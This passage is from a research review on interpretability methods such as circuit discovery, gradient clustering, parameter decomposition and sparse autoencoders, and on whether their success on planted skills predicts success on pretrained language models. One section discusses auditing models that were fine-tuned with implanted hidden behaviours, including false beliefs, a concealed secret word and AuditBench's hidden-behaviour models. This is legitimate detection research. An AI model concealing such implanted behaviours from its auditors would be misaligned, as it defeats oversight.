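5. Build the mechanism by hand and compare more than the loss. The hand-built network for recognising names solved the task perfectly, but the trained one still worked differently. The weights and the effects of interventions should match too.

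6. Test outside the training distribution. Braun and colleagues had evaluated each network only on inputs as sparse as those it had trained on. By varying this, the later researchers found two distinct solutions. Networks trained on sparse inputs handled all features partially, while those trained on dense inputs gave about half the features a neuron each and approximated the others with a constant.

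7. Train several networks with different random seeds. As the pruned parity networks showed, a key that is right for one seed may be wrong for the next.

8. If a method is supposed to separate two skills, confirm first that the network keeps them apart. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue told the network to copy a token from the prompt, and another told it to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. They ablated components directly and found six networks in which the rules relied on different parts. Only then did they run their circuit-finding procedure, which detected the difference in those networks. This made it more credible that the same procedure had found no separate mechanisms for rare and common words in the Pythia models.

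## Can methods separate known tasks mixed inside a pretrained language model?

Methods can separate known tasks when the tasks are very different, but the evidence is weaker for finer distinctions. In the main test, Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from up to four tasks and clustered them by the connections that mattered for each prompt. Every cluster contained prompts from only one task, but there were more clusters than tasks. When the prompts came from different versions of a single task, the method beat random grouping only in the clearest cases.

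This kind of testbed is halfway between a planted network and an ordinary language model. As with planted skills, the designers choose the tasks and hide the labels from the method. But the model learned the tasks in its ordinary training, so the designers know only which task each prompt belongs to, and nobody knows for certain which mechanisms the model uses on it.

### One circuit for two tasks

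Rai and colleagues used four tasks:

- indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task described earlier
- entity binding, where the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose in box C, then completes "Box D contains the"
- addition, such as "10 + 50 ="
- sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list of names

They ran each model only on tasks it does reasonably well. They used all four tasks for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all but addition for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and only IOI and sequence completion for GPT-2 Small.

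Before trying to separate the tasks, they checked what happens when nobody does. They ran an ordinary circuit-finding method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, on 600 prompts from one task, 600 from another, or a half-and-half mixture of the same size. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's edges. For addition and entity binding in Llama, the faithfulness scores were:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
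|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The full model scores 1 and the fully ablated model scores 0, so the addition circuit did worse at entity binding than the fully ablated model. The circuit from the mixture did well on both tasks. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It was mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits, but a researcher who saw only its faithfulness would have no reason to suspect this.

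The same thing happened in all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with this method, and in seven of nine tested with plain edge attribution patching, a cruder approximation. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it had effectively dropped entity binding. Mixing can therefore go unnoticed, but it doesn't always.

### Grouping the prompts first

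Data-driven circuit discovery, the alternative that Rai and colleagues propose, sorts the prompts into groups and then finds a circuit for each group. Their version of the sorting works as follows:

1. Compute an importance score for every edge on each prompt separately. In Llama, that means about a million scores per prompt.
2. For each prompt, take the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total importance, ignoring signs. Mark those edges 1 and all others 0.
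3. Compress each prompt's list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Cluster the prompts with k-means.

Ignoring signs makes two prompts that depend on the same edges look alike, even if those edges push the output in opposite directions. This avoids the trouble QDG has with opposite labels on parity.

The clustering never sees the task labels, but scoring the edges requires a correct answer, a wrong answer and an altered version of each prompt, so the method isn't fully unsupervised. The researchers designed the alterations separately for each task. They replaced a name for IOI, the letter of the box in the question for entity binding, and the whole sum for addition. Ordinary text doesn't come with such altered versions. The scores also depend on the difference between a prompt and its altered version,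 so the clusters may partly reflect the kind of alteration.

### Different tasks

Each mixture contained about 1,000 prompts, with several variants of every task. Some IOI prompts, for example, had two people, some had three, and some replaced the names with labels like "Person X". Rai and colleagues chose the number of clusters using the gap statistic, a standard criterion that compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in random data.

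| Model | Tasks | Variants | Clusters | Range across four clustering procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2 | 6 | 7 | 6–12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 8 | 7 | 7–13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 13 | 11 | 9–11 |

No cluster in the main results mixed tasks. But GPT-2's two tasks ended up in seven clusters, and the number changed with the clustering procedure. The clusters also didn't match the six variants. Two of the four IOI clusters were mostly prompts with letter labels, and the three sequence-completion clusters mixed patterns of different lengths. The extra clusters could reflect real differences in how GPT-2 handles the prompts or be arbitrary splits, and the known labels aren't enough to tell which.

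In GPT-2, the circuits from sequence-completion clusters worked on held-out sequence-completion prompts and scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and the reverse held for the IOI circuits. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked on both tasks. These results confirm the boundary between the tasks, but they give less support to the splits within IOI, because only one of the two letter-label clusters had a circuit that worked best on letter-label prompts.

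Separating these tasks may also be easy. A sum looks nothing like a sentence about Mary and John, so a method that compared only the words would probably separate them too. Random groups are a weak baseline because they don't show whether the edge scores provide any information beyond the text.

### Variants of a single task

Variants of one task are a harder test because their prompts look much more alike. Researchers need evidence that a model handles two variants differently before expecting a method to separate them. Rai and colleagues built 32 variants across the four tasks and found a circuit for each. They then tested each circuit on the variants that differed from its own in one respect, such as the number of people in the sentence. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than resampling the test prompts could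 explain.

Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one and 7 in neither. One-way transfer is hard to interpret because the model might use two overlapping mechanisms, or one mechanism that includes the other. In Qwen, for example, the entity-binding circuit for questions about the first item in a list of eight scored 0.27 on questions about the last item, where the last-item circuit scored 0.93. The last-item circuit also did better than the first-item circuit on first-item questions.

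The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. One is IOI with names and with letter labels in GPT-2:

| Circuit found on | Score on names | Score on letter labels |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Letter labels | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Even these seven aren't equally strong. Three of them come from names against letter labels, one in each model. Three of the seven passed the threshold by two percentage points or less in one direction.

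The clustering separated the two variants in all seven pairs. All the IOI prompts, and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts, were in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. But when Rai and colleagues found a circuit for each cluster, only four of the seven pairs showed a clear two-block pattern, in which different circuits covered different variants. A fifth showed a weaker version. Random groups produced a boundary in two of the seven pairs, and the sample is very small. On the other 129 pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random groups.

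These results also depend on telling the method how many clusters to find. On the within-task mixtures, which had only two or three variants, the gap statistic chose a median of 10 clusters. That spread each variant over several clusters, so no circuit could represent a variant. Rai and colleagues therefore set the number of clusters to the number of variants, which they call an "oracle choice". The random groups used the same number, so the comparison with them is fair. Rai and colleagues describe choosing the number automatically as an open problem.

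### Why task labels are only a stand-in

A perfect match with the labels wouldn't prove that a method had found the mechanisms. In Llama, the shortest sequence-completion patterns had their own cluster, with 199 of its 200 prompts. Yet the circuits for all three pattern lengths transferred to one another, which suggests a shared mechanism. The clustering may have picked up a difference in the input that doesn't change the computation. Different edges don't prove different mechanisms, since several circuits can perform the same task. Two halves of a single variant gave circuits with an edge overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of only 0.58, where 1 would mean identical circuits.

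A mismatch with the labels is just as ambiguous. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) clusters 22 tasks by how strongly each activates a model's attention heads, and finds five groups that recur across nine models. An easy and a hard set of multiple-choice questions were always grouped together, and in seven of the nine models, identifying the language of a text was grouped with formal tasks. A method that merged the two question sets would score worse against the task labels, but it might describe the model correctly.

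Clustering gradients, as QDG does, has matched the labels in one study of mixed data but not in another. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) mixed maths solutions written by two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and clustered each solution's gradient in a third model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The clusters recovered which model had written each solution with an F1 of 98.7%. *GradientSpace* (2025) reports that gradient clusters on a mixture of finance, creative writing, maths and coding didn't follow those labels. In one cluster, words such as "function" and "return" were prominent alongside "price" and "calculate".

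The GradientSpace researchers conclude that gradients track what examples teach a model rather than their topic. That is plausible, but poor clustering could also produce mixed clusters. The 98.7% also doesn't show that the method found two mechanisms. The two authors probably wrote in different styles, and a gradient describes how the model would have to change to imitate each author, not how it solves a problem.

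### Skills added by fine-tuning

Researchers can plant a chosen skill in a realistic network by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small dataset. Most tests that do this plant one behaviour per model and let the method compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tested their method on ten such models. The planted behaviours included false beliefs, a secret word that the model only hints at, and a preference learned from number sequences. The method builds on the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of directions for both the original and the fine-tuned model. A direction that is strong only in the fine-tuned model may represent something fine-tuning added. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss narrow changes because such changes contribute little to the reconstruction error,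 so Kassem and colleagues added a loss for the difference between the two models' activations. They examined the three directions most specific to the fine-tuned model, out of roughly 17,000 to 20,000. They report that the method reliably found directions that caused the planted behaviours, meaning that strengthening or weakening these directions changed what the models did.

This tests whether a method can recover a planted change without being told the behaviour, but there is only one change to find, so it doesn't test whether the method can count skills or keep them apart. Access to the original model also makes the task much easier, because it reveals what was there before fine-tuning. Fine-tuned skills may also be unusually easy to find, since *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training leaves clear traces when one compares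 the two models.

Methods still miss some planted behaviours. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two ways of describing how a fine-tuned model's outputs differ from the original's, one using a sparse autoencoder and the other a language model. Neither detected that one model had learned to assume its user was female. The researchers point out that no method of this type can find a difference that doesn't appear in the outputs.

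Here too, a model may lack the behaviour it is documented to have. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with hidden behaviours that researchers implanted using several training techniques. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), by a different team, checked 13 of them before using them as a testbed. A model passed if it showed its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Only seven passed, so a discovery method that found nothing in the other six might have been right.

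Results also depend on how the designers planted the behaviour. In AuditBench, an automated investigator had more success with models trained on synthetic documents than with models trained on demonstrations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes the same point about narrow fine-tuning in general and adds that it is unclear whether a tool that helps on implanted behaviours will also help on natural ones.

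Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, worked with a much longer list of known skills. Each skill was a document of instructions that they or others had converted into a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights for a frozen model. They trained a writer model on thousands of pairs of documents and adapters, then used it to reconstruct the documents for 37 new skills. This doesn't test discovery, because the method is supervised and each adapter holds one skill, but it does show that the difficulty depends on what training stored. When the adapter had stored the document's text, the writer recovered 39% to 44% of the key instructions, compared with about 1% when it ran with the wrong adapter. When the adapter had learned only the behaviour, which Swadha and colleagues call the more common case in practice, trained writers recovered 1% to 2%.

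Skills are also hard to tell apart by their weights. Adapters for different skills had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, and only 11.6% of their energy (the sum of squared weights) was specific to the skill. Clustering raw adapters would therefore mostly reflect what they have in common. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) describes an earlier result consistent with this, in which fine-tuned models clustered by subject when compared by shifts in their activations, but poorly when compared by weights.

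## How well does success on planted skills predict success on pretrained language models?

Success on planted skills has so far predicted little about success on pretrained language models, though failure has been more informative. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make many of the same mistakes on artificial activations as on real ones. Parameter decomposition recovers planted directions almost exactly in toy networks, but two runs on the same language model return noticeably different components.

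Results on planted skills could predict results on pretrained language models in several ways. Methods might rank the same on both, so that the method that recovers more planted skills also works better on a language model. A method might also fail in the same ways on both, such as by merging rare skills. Or success on planted skills might justify believing that the units a method finds in a language model are real mechanisms. Any one of these could be true without the others; for example, the ranking could be the same even if every method returned mostly wrong units.

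The evidence is mixed on whether rankings of circuit-finding methods carry over to pretrained language models. ACDC behaved fairly similarly on InterpBench's networks and on ordinarily trained ones. But overwriting activations with zeros, which gave perfect recovery on compiled networks, did worse than the alternative on all three language-model tasks.

### Gradient clusters in a Pythia model

Michaud and colleagues ran QDG, which clusters examples by the similarity of their gradients, on both a planted network and a pretrained model, so we can compare its errors on the two. On the parity network, cluster sizes fell off too slowly with rank, with a slope of −1.1 instead of −1.4. On the smallest Pythia model, they fell off too quickly, with a slope of −1.24 instead of the expected −1.08.

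The expected value for Pythia comes from a theory, since nobody has a list of the model's skills. If the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), and every skill takes up the same number of weights, the loss of a model with N weights should fall as

L(N) − L(∞) ∝ N^−α

The mean loss of the six smaller Pythia models fell roughly as N^−0.083, which gives α = 0.083 and a slope of −1.083. The largest model didn't fit the trend, so Michaud and colleagues left it out.

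They consider the measured slope compatible with the theory because they put its uncertainty at 0.2 or more, which is a wide margin. In the theory, giving a model ten times as many weights divides its removable loss by 10^α, which is 1.2 for the expected slope and 1.7 for the measured one. Slopes within 0.2 of the measured one give factors from 1.1 to 2.8. If QDG had flattened the slope by 0.3, as it did on parity, the true slope would be about −1.5, far from the theory's prediction. QDG's error probably depends on the data, so the parity result can't be used to correct the language-model result.

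The sample was also small for this measurement. Michaud and colleagues measured the slope between ranks 100 and 1,000. If the model had learned 5,000 skills at the expected frequencies, 10,000 tokens would contain about ten examples of the 100th most common skill and, on average, less than one of the 1,000th. Cluster sizes in that range may reflect how the algorithm divides up leftover tokens more than how often the model uses each skill.

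Another difficulty is that the clusters contain only tokens to which the smallest model gave a probability of about 90% or more, while the exponent 0.083 describes what larger models add. Comparing the clusters with this exponent assumes that one power law covers both the skills the smallest model has and those it lacks.

The clusters are more encouraging than the slope. In most of them, the examples all have the same next token, and Michaud and colleagues found on inspection that the examples usually also shared a reason for predicting it. They got similar results with TinyStories-33M, a language model trained on simple children's stories. One cluster contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained predictions of a comma after an opening phrase such as "One day". A more interesting cluster seemed to involve choosing a noun that the story had mentioned earlier.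 Grouping examples by the next token alone would produce many of the same clusters, so a comparison with that baseline would show how much the gradients add.

Michaud and colleagues don't report how many skills QDG recovered on the parity network, so QDG has no known success on planted skills yet that could carry over to pretrained language models.

### Sparse directions in gradients

Rosser's sparse decomposition of gradients returned 500 directions, five of which had a coherence above 0.5. Coherence measures agreement among the gradients that use a direction most. The five directions corresponded to short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no classification, simple arithmetic, and sorting items into categories.

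Rosser takes this as evidence that gradients reflect how the model responds rather than what the text is about. But the 5,000 examples came from a mixture that already included arithmetic, grammar correction and classification as separate tasks, so the method rediscovered categories that people had built into the data, much as in a planted test. The gradients also covered only the 2.2 million weights that fine-tuning had added to the model, so the directions describe what the model learns from the fine-tuning data and don't show which skills it learned in pretraining.

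The results depended heavily on one setting, the penalty that keeps the number of directions per example small:

| Penalty | Typical number of examples per direction | Directions with coherence above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 2,500 | 3 |
| 0.1 | about 100 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

On a planted network, one could choose the penalty that recovers the most skills and then check whether it also works on other networks. Here, coherence guided the choice of penalty instead.

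Steering is a separate test of whether the directions matter. Changing the weights along the yes-or-no direction raised the share of yes-or-no answers from 39% to 51%, and the opposite change lowered it to 0%. Another direction cut the share of replies asking for missing input from 50% to 0%. However, at high strengths the yes-or-no direction made the model incoherent, which also stops it from giving yes-or-no answers. Steering shows that a direction influences a behaviour, but not that the direction is the mechanism behind it.

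### Splitting a language model's weights

Parameter decomposition has the best record on planted mechanisms, so its results on a language model matter most for judging whether the units it finds are real. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on a subset of the Pile, a large text dataset. Its method keeps the rank-one pieces and random masks of its predecessor, SPD, and adds masks optimised to do as much damage as possible.

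The researchers allowed 38,912 pieces for the model's 24 weight matrices, and the decomposition used about 10,000 of them. An average token needed 205 of these, or about 2%. The pieces look sensible, since a language model asked which of several examples didn't belong answered about as successfully for them as for the features of transcoders trained in the usual way.

The pieces looked sensible but only partly reproduced the model's performance. To measure this, the researchers found how far through its training the original model had the same loss as the decomposed one. With every piece switched on, the decomposed model matched the original at 82% of its training. This fell to 27% with random masks on the unneeded pieces, and to between 8% and 12% with only the needed pieces. In the worst of these cases the loss rises only from 2.71 to about 3.0, but closing that gap took most of the original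 training run. The paper cites an SAE that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 and recovered 10%, though such figures are hard to compare between models.

A stricter test lets an optimiser adjust the pieces that the method marks as unnecessary, one step at a time, to push the output as far as possible from the original. The distance is a KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original model |
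|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

With 20 steps, the decomposed model still produces partly sensible text. With 160, it gives practically no probability to words that were likely under the original model. If the supposedly unnecessary pieces were unnecessary in every combination, the number of steps should not matter.

However, the researchers argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable. The toy models suggest that even a correct decomposition might eventually break, because an optimiser with thousands of pieces to adjust can add up the small interference effects of superposition. We can't tell from the language model alone whether a correct decomposition should survive 160 steps. Running the same attack on a planted network with thousands of overlapping mechanisms, where the correct decomposition is known, would give a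 standard of comparison.

One toy result carried over to the language model. SAEs tend to return finer features when given more units, which is called feature splitting. The researchers saw no feature splitting on toy models with known mechanisms. When they varied the number of available pieces in the language model by a factor of eight, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the transcoders used nearly every unit they were given.

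A stable count can still be wrong, since a method that always merges the same mechanisms would also give a stable count. The researchers saw signs of merging in some decompositions, where a few pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the piece's direction and another when it pointed the opposite way. They explain the problem with a theoretical toy network that packs 64 circuits into layers of 21 neurons. Only one circuit is active at a time, and certain groups of eight add up to a single rank-one matrix. A penalty on the number of active pieces is the same for that matrix as for eight separate pieces, because one piece is active either way. They therefore added a penalty on pieces that are active too often. This planted construction explained a failure seen in a real model, which is perhaps the most practical use of such constructions.

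### Do two runs find the same pieces?

The true skills in a pretrained language model are unknown, but researchers can at least check whether separate runs of a method give the same results. On the toy models, the recovered directions matched the planted ones with a cosine similarity of about 1.00. Vigouroux and Sharkey report cosine similarities of 0.48 for output directions and 0.51 for input directions between two full decompositions of the four-layer language model that started from different random seeds. Random directions in 768 dimensions would rarely reach 0.2, so the two runs found similar directions, but not the same ones.

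This doesn't prove that either run is wrong, because two runs can split a higher-rank mechanism into different but equally correct pieces. The researchers have an algorithm for grouping the pieces but seldom used it because they found single pieces easy enough to interpret.

Vigouroux and Sharkey's own method, which decomposes only what the model uses on chosen inputs, was more consistent. They applied it to two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Two runs agreed closely, especially on input directions. They then compared a joint decomposition of both prompts with a separate decomposition of each. Of the 77 pieces in the joint decomposition, 18 matched only the numpy decomposition, 19 matched only the pandas one, and 32 matched both. The other 8 had no strong match.

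Agreement between repeated runs is necessary for a correct answer but not sufficient, because the runs share the method's biases. For example, on the network with deliberately duplicated mechanisms, a second run could easily miss a spare copy too.

Interventions are better evidence. In a larger, 12-layer transformer, Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 pieces for the same two prompts. Deleting the pieces specific to one prompt removed the model's ability to complete it and had almost no effect on other text. They then took two pairs of pieces and swapped the directions that each pair writes to. The edited model wrote "pd" after "import numpy as" and "np" after "import pandas as", and its predictions elsewhere barely changed.

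The decomposition hadn't been trained to make such swaps work, so this was a real prediction about the model. The paper tests only these two pairs, though, and describes short memorised phrases as an easy target. A broader test used all code in CSS, the language for styling web pages, and returned 1,638 pieces. A model built from only those pieces had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. Neither experiment measures how many mechanisms the method missed.

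### Artificial activations with realistic features

SynthSAEBench is the most deliberate attempt to make planted features resemble those of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate each artificial activation in four steps:

1. Draw a random number for each of the 16,384 features and switch on those whose number exceeds a cutoff. Rare features have high cutoffs. The numbers partly depend on 25 shared factors, so some features tend to occur together.
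2. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature can be on only if its parent is on, and at most one child of the same parent can be on. "Dog" requires "animal", for example, and excludes "bird".
3. Give each active feature a random strength, and scale the strength of a child by that of its parent.
4. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength and add up the results, along with a constant vector.

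Two settings come from real models. The activations have about the same length as those in one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The designers estimate that the directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2b, Google's 2-billion-parameter model.

SAEs trained on these activations reproduced five findings from language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the input from their first few units alone, give the best features despite poor reconstruction.
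- Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their active units one after another, reconstruct well but give poor features.
- SAE units detect known concepts less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
- Allowing more active units trades precision against recall.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU, two rules for deciding which units are active, perform almost equally well.

Three of these five findings are about rankings, so they are better evidence that rankings carry over than the results from circuit-finding methods. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that performance on the benchmark "transfers to results on real LLM SAEs". But all five findings were known when they built the benchmark, and reproducing a known result is easier than predicting a new one. The planted data did help explain why Matching Pursuit SAEs have lower reconstruction error: they exploit the interference between overlapping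 directions without learning the true directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a lower bound. SAEs assume that activations are sums of feature directions, and the benchmark's activations are built that way. A type of SAE that fails on it therefore has "little hope" on a language model, while one that succeeds may still fail there. This argument is reasonable, but Lindner and colleagues' reservation about compiled transformers applies here too: a good method might fail the test because it depends on a property that only real models have. The planted directions are random apart from a step that reduces their overlap, whereas a language model might arrange related features in a structured way that an SAE could use. The benchmark also includes no computation on the features, so it tests whether a method finds what a network represents, but not whether it finds how the network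 uses it.

### Checking the scores as well as the methods

Researchers compare SAEs on language models using indirect scores, since the true features are unknown. If those scores are unreliable, it is hard to tell whether a ranking of SAEs on planted data also holds on language models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six scores from SAEBench, the standard collection of such scores, partly using planted features.

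To check the score against planted features, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five types at seven sparsity levels. The controls were three damaged SAEs, with random or shuffled weights, and one perfect SAE built from the true features. Each SAE had 4,096 units, so Chanin treated the 4,096 most common features as learnable and used tasks about the others as negative controls. The goal of some tasks was to detect whether a single feature was active. Others used combinations, because a human concept such as "the letter L" might correspond to two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase. A good score should rise with the SAE's true quality.

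One of the scores, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), starts from a classifier trained on data in which two concepts always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. It measures how much of the resulting bias disappears after deleting the SAE units tied to the unwanted concept. When many units were deleted, SAEs that were better when judged against the planted skills tended to score lower. On SAEs for Gemma-2-2b, the score with 500 units deleted fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. The fault therefore appears both with planted skills and in a pretrained model.

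Targeted Probe Perturbation, a related score, also fell during training on Gemma. It was noisy too. Across five reruns on one unchanged SAE, each deleting 50 units, the score's standard deviation was 23% of its mean. Chanin recommends against using either score.

The most reliable measure trains simple classifiers on SAE units for 113 datasets. Its reruns varied by only about 0.2%, but it still distinguished poorly between slightly different versions of the same type of SAE. Chanin trained four such versions with three random seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the versions that were clearly larger than random variation. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, which tests on planted features show is a poor guide to quality. The measures also ranked the versions differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four very different SAEs.

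Two of the six scores can't be checked on planted features. In one, a language model writes a description of a unit, and a second model uses the description to predict when the unit will be active. The other tests whether one can change a single attribute of an entity without affecting its other attributes. Artificial features have no meaning in words, so planted data can't validate the kind of judgement people rely on most when they read a list of units from a language model.

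### Why a language model may be a different problem

Every example in multitask sparse parity is monogenic (it relies on one skill), but most tokens in the Pythia models appear to be polygenic (they rely on several). If a prediction uses three skills equally and their gradients are perpendicular, its gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each of them. QDG then has to put the example into one of three equally good groups, a weakness it could have even with a perfect score on parity.

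The Pythia test also avoided some of the difficulty, because Michaud and colleagues chose tokens with very low loss, partly on the hunch that these were more likely to be monogenic. SynthSAEBench is harder in this respect because many features are active at once.

The evidence on polygenic tokens also has gaps. It comes from one training run for each size of Pythia model, so a sudden drop in the loss on a token could be noise. A gradual drop doesn't prove that many skills are involved, since the model might be slowly getting better at one skill.

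Planted skills also differ from those in pretrained language models in how they depend on one another. Michaud and colleagues treat skills as independent but suggest that a graph of dependencies might be more accurate. The hierarchy in SynthSAEBench specifies only which features occur together. No feature is computed from its parent, whereas a language model might compute the subject of a sentence from the grammatical roles of its words.

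The number of skills in a pretrained model is also unknown. QDG's 400 clusters and Rosser's 500 directions were set by hand, and the standard criterion that Rai and colleagues tried gave far more clusters than there were task variants. Weight decomposition doesn't need the number set in advance, but the number it produces depends on how a piece is defined. One cutoff gave about 10,000 pieces for the main decomposition, and another gave 6,500 to 7,000 in the runs that varied the capacity.

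The most serious problem is that a language model may not have a list of separate skills. Michaud and colleagues begin their argument for discrete skills by observing that some problems require specific computations. A model that continues "2534 + 7261 =" has to do arithmetic, because memorising every sum would be very inefficient. They also point to induction heads, copying mechanisms that form abruptly during training and appear in language models of different sizes. If everything a model learns were like this, understanding the model would only require listing its skills.

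They have substantial doubts themselves. Most behaviour improves gradually with scale. This could be because most predictions depend on many discrete skills, but they concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. Larger models might also learn differently, instead of adding new skills to those of smaller ones.

A testbed with planted skills can't show whether a pretrained model's skills are discrete, because its designer chose to make the planted skills discrete. A clustering algorithm set to find 400 clusters will return 400 even if the data has no natural clusters. A useful control would be to run a discovery method on a network trained on a task with no separate parts and check whether the output looks just as cleanly separated.

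### Measuring transfer directly

A direct test would compare many methods on both kinds of network. Researchers would score each method on planted networks that they hadn't used to tune it, then run it with the same settings on several pretrained models. The score on pretrained models would need to be independent of any answer key and of the method's training objective. One candidate is how accurately researchers can use the recovered units to predict the results of new interventions, such as deleting a unit or swapping the outputs of two. The rank correlation between the planted scores and the language-model scores would measure how well the ranking of methods carries over.

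The test would need a fair number of methods. With six, the rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level, and with ten it has to reach about 0.65. Noise in the scores makes this harder:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Reliability here is the correlation between two repeated measurements of the same methods. If the planted score is perfectly reliable and the language-model score has a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.8 between the two scores will be measured as about 0.4. Chanin's results suggest that reliability could realistically be poor when the methods are similar.

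Such a test could rank methods without showing that any of them finds most of a model's mechanisms. Researchers could measure that by mixing a few artificial tasks, at chosen frequencies, into a small language model's pretraining text and checking whether each method finds them among the skills learned from ordinary text. The artificial tasks might be easier to find than natural skills, as narrowly fine-tuned skills seem to be, so the result could overestimate how many of those natural skills each method finds.

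Each of the studies above covers only part of this experiment. Vigouroux and Sharkey come closest to testing whether the units are real, since they recover known mechanisms in a toy network and then predict interventions in language models, but they study one method and a few behaviours. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso come closest on rankings. They compare five types of SAE on planted features and set the results against earlier ones from language models. Those earlier results rely largely on SAEBench, a collection whose scores Chanin later found to be noisier than researchers had assumed.
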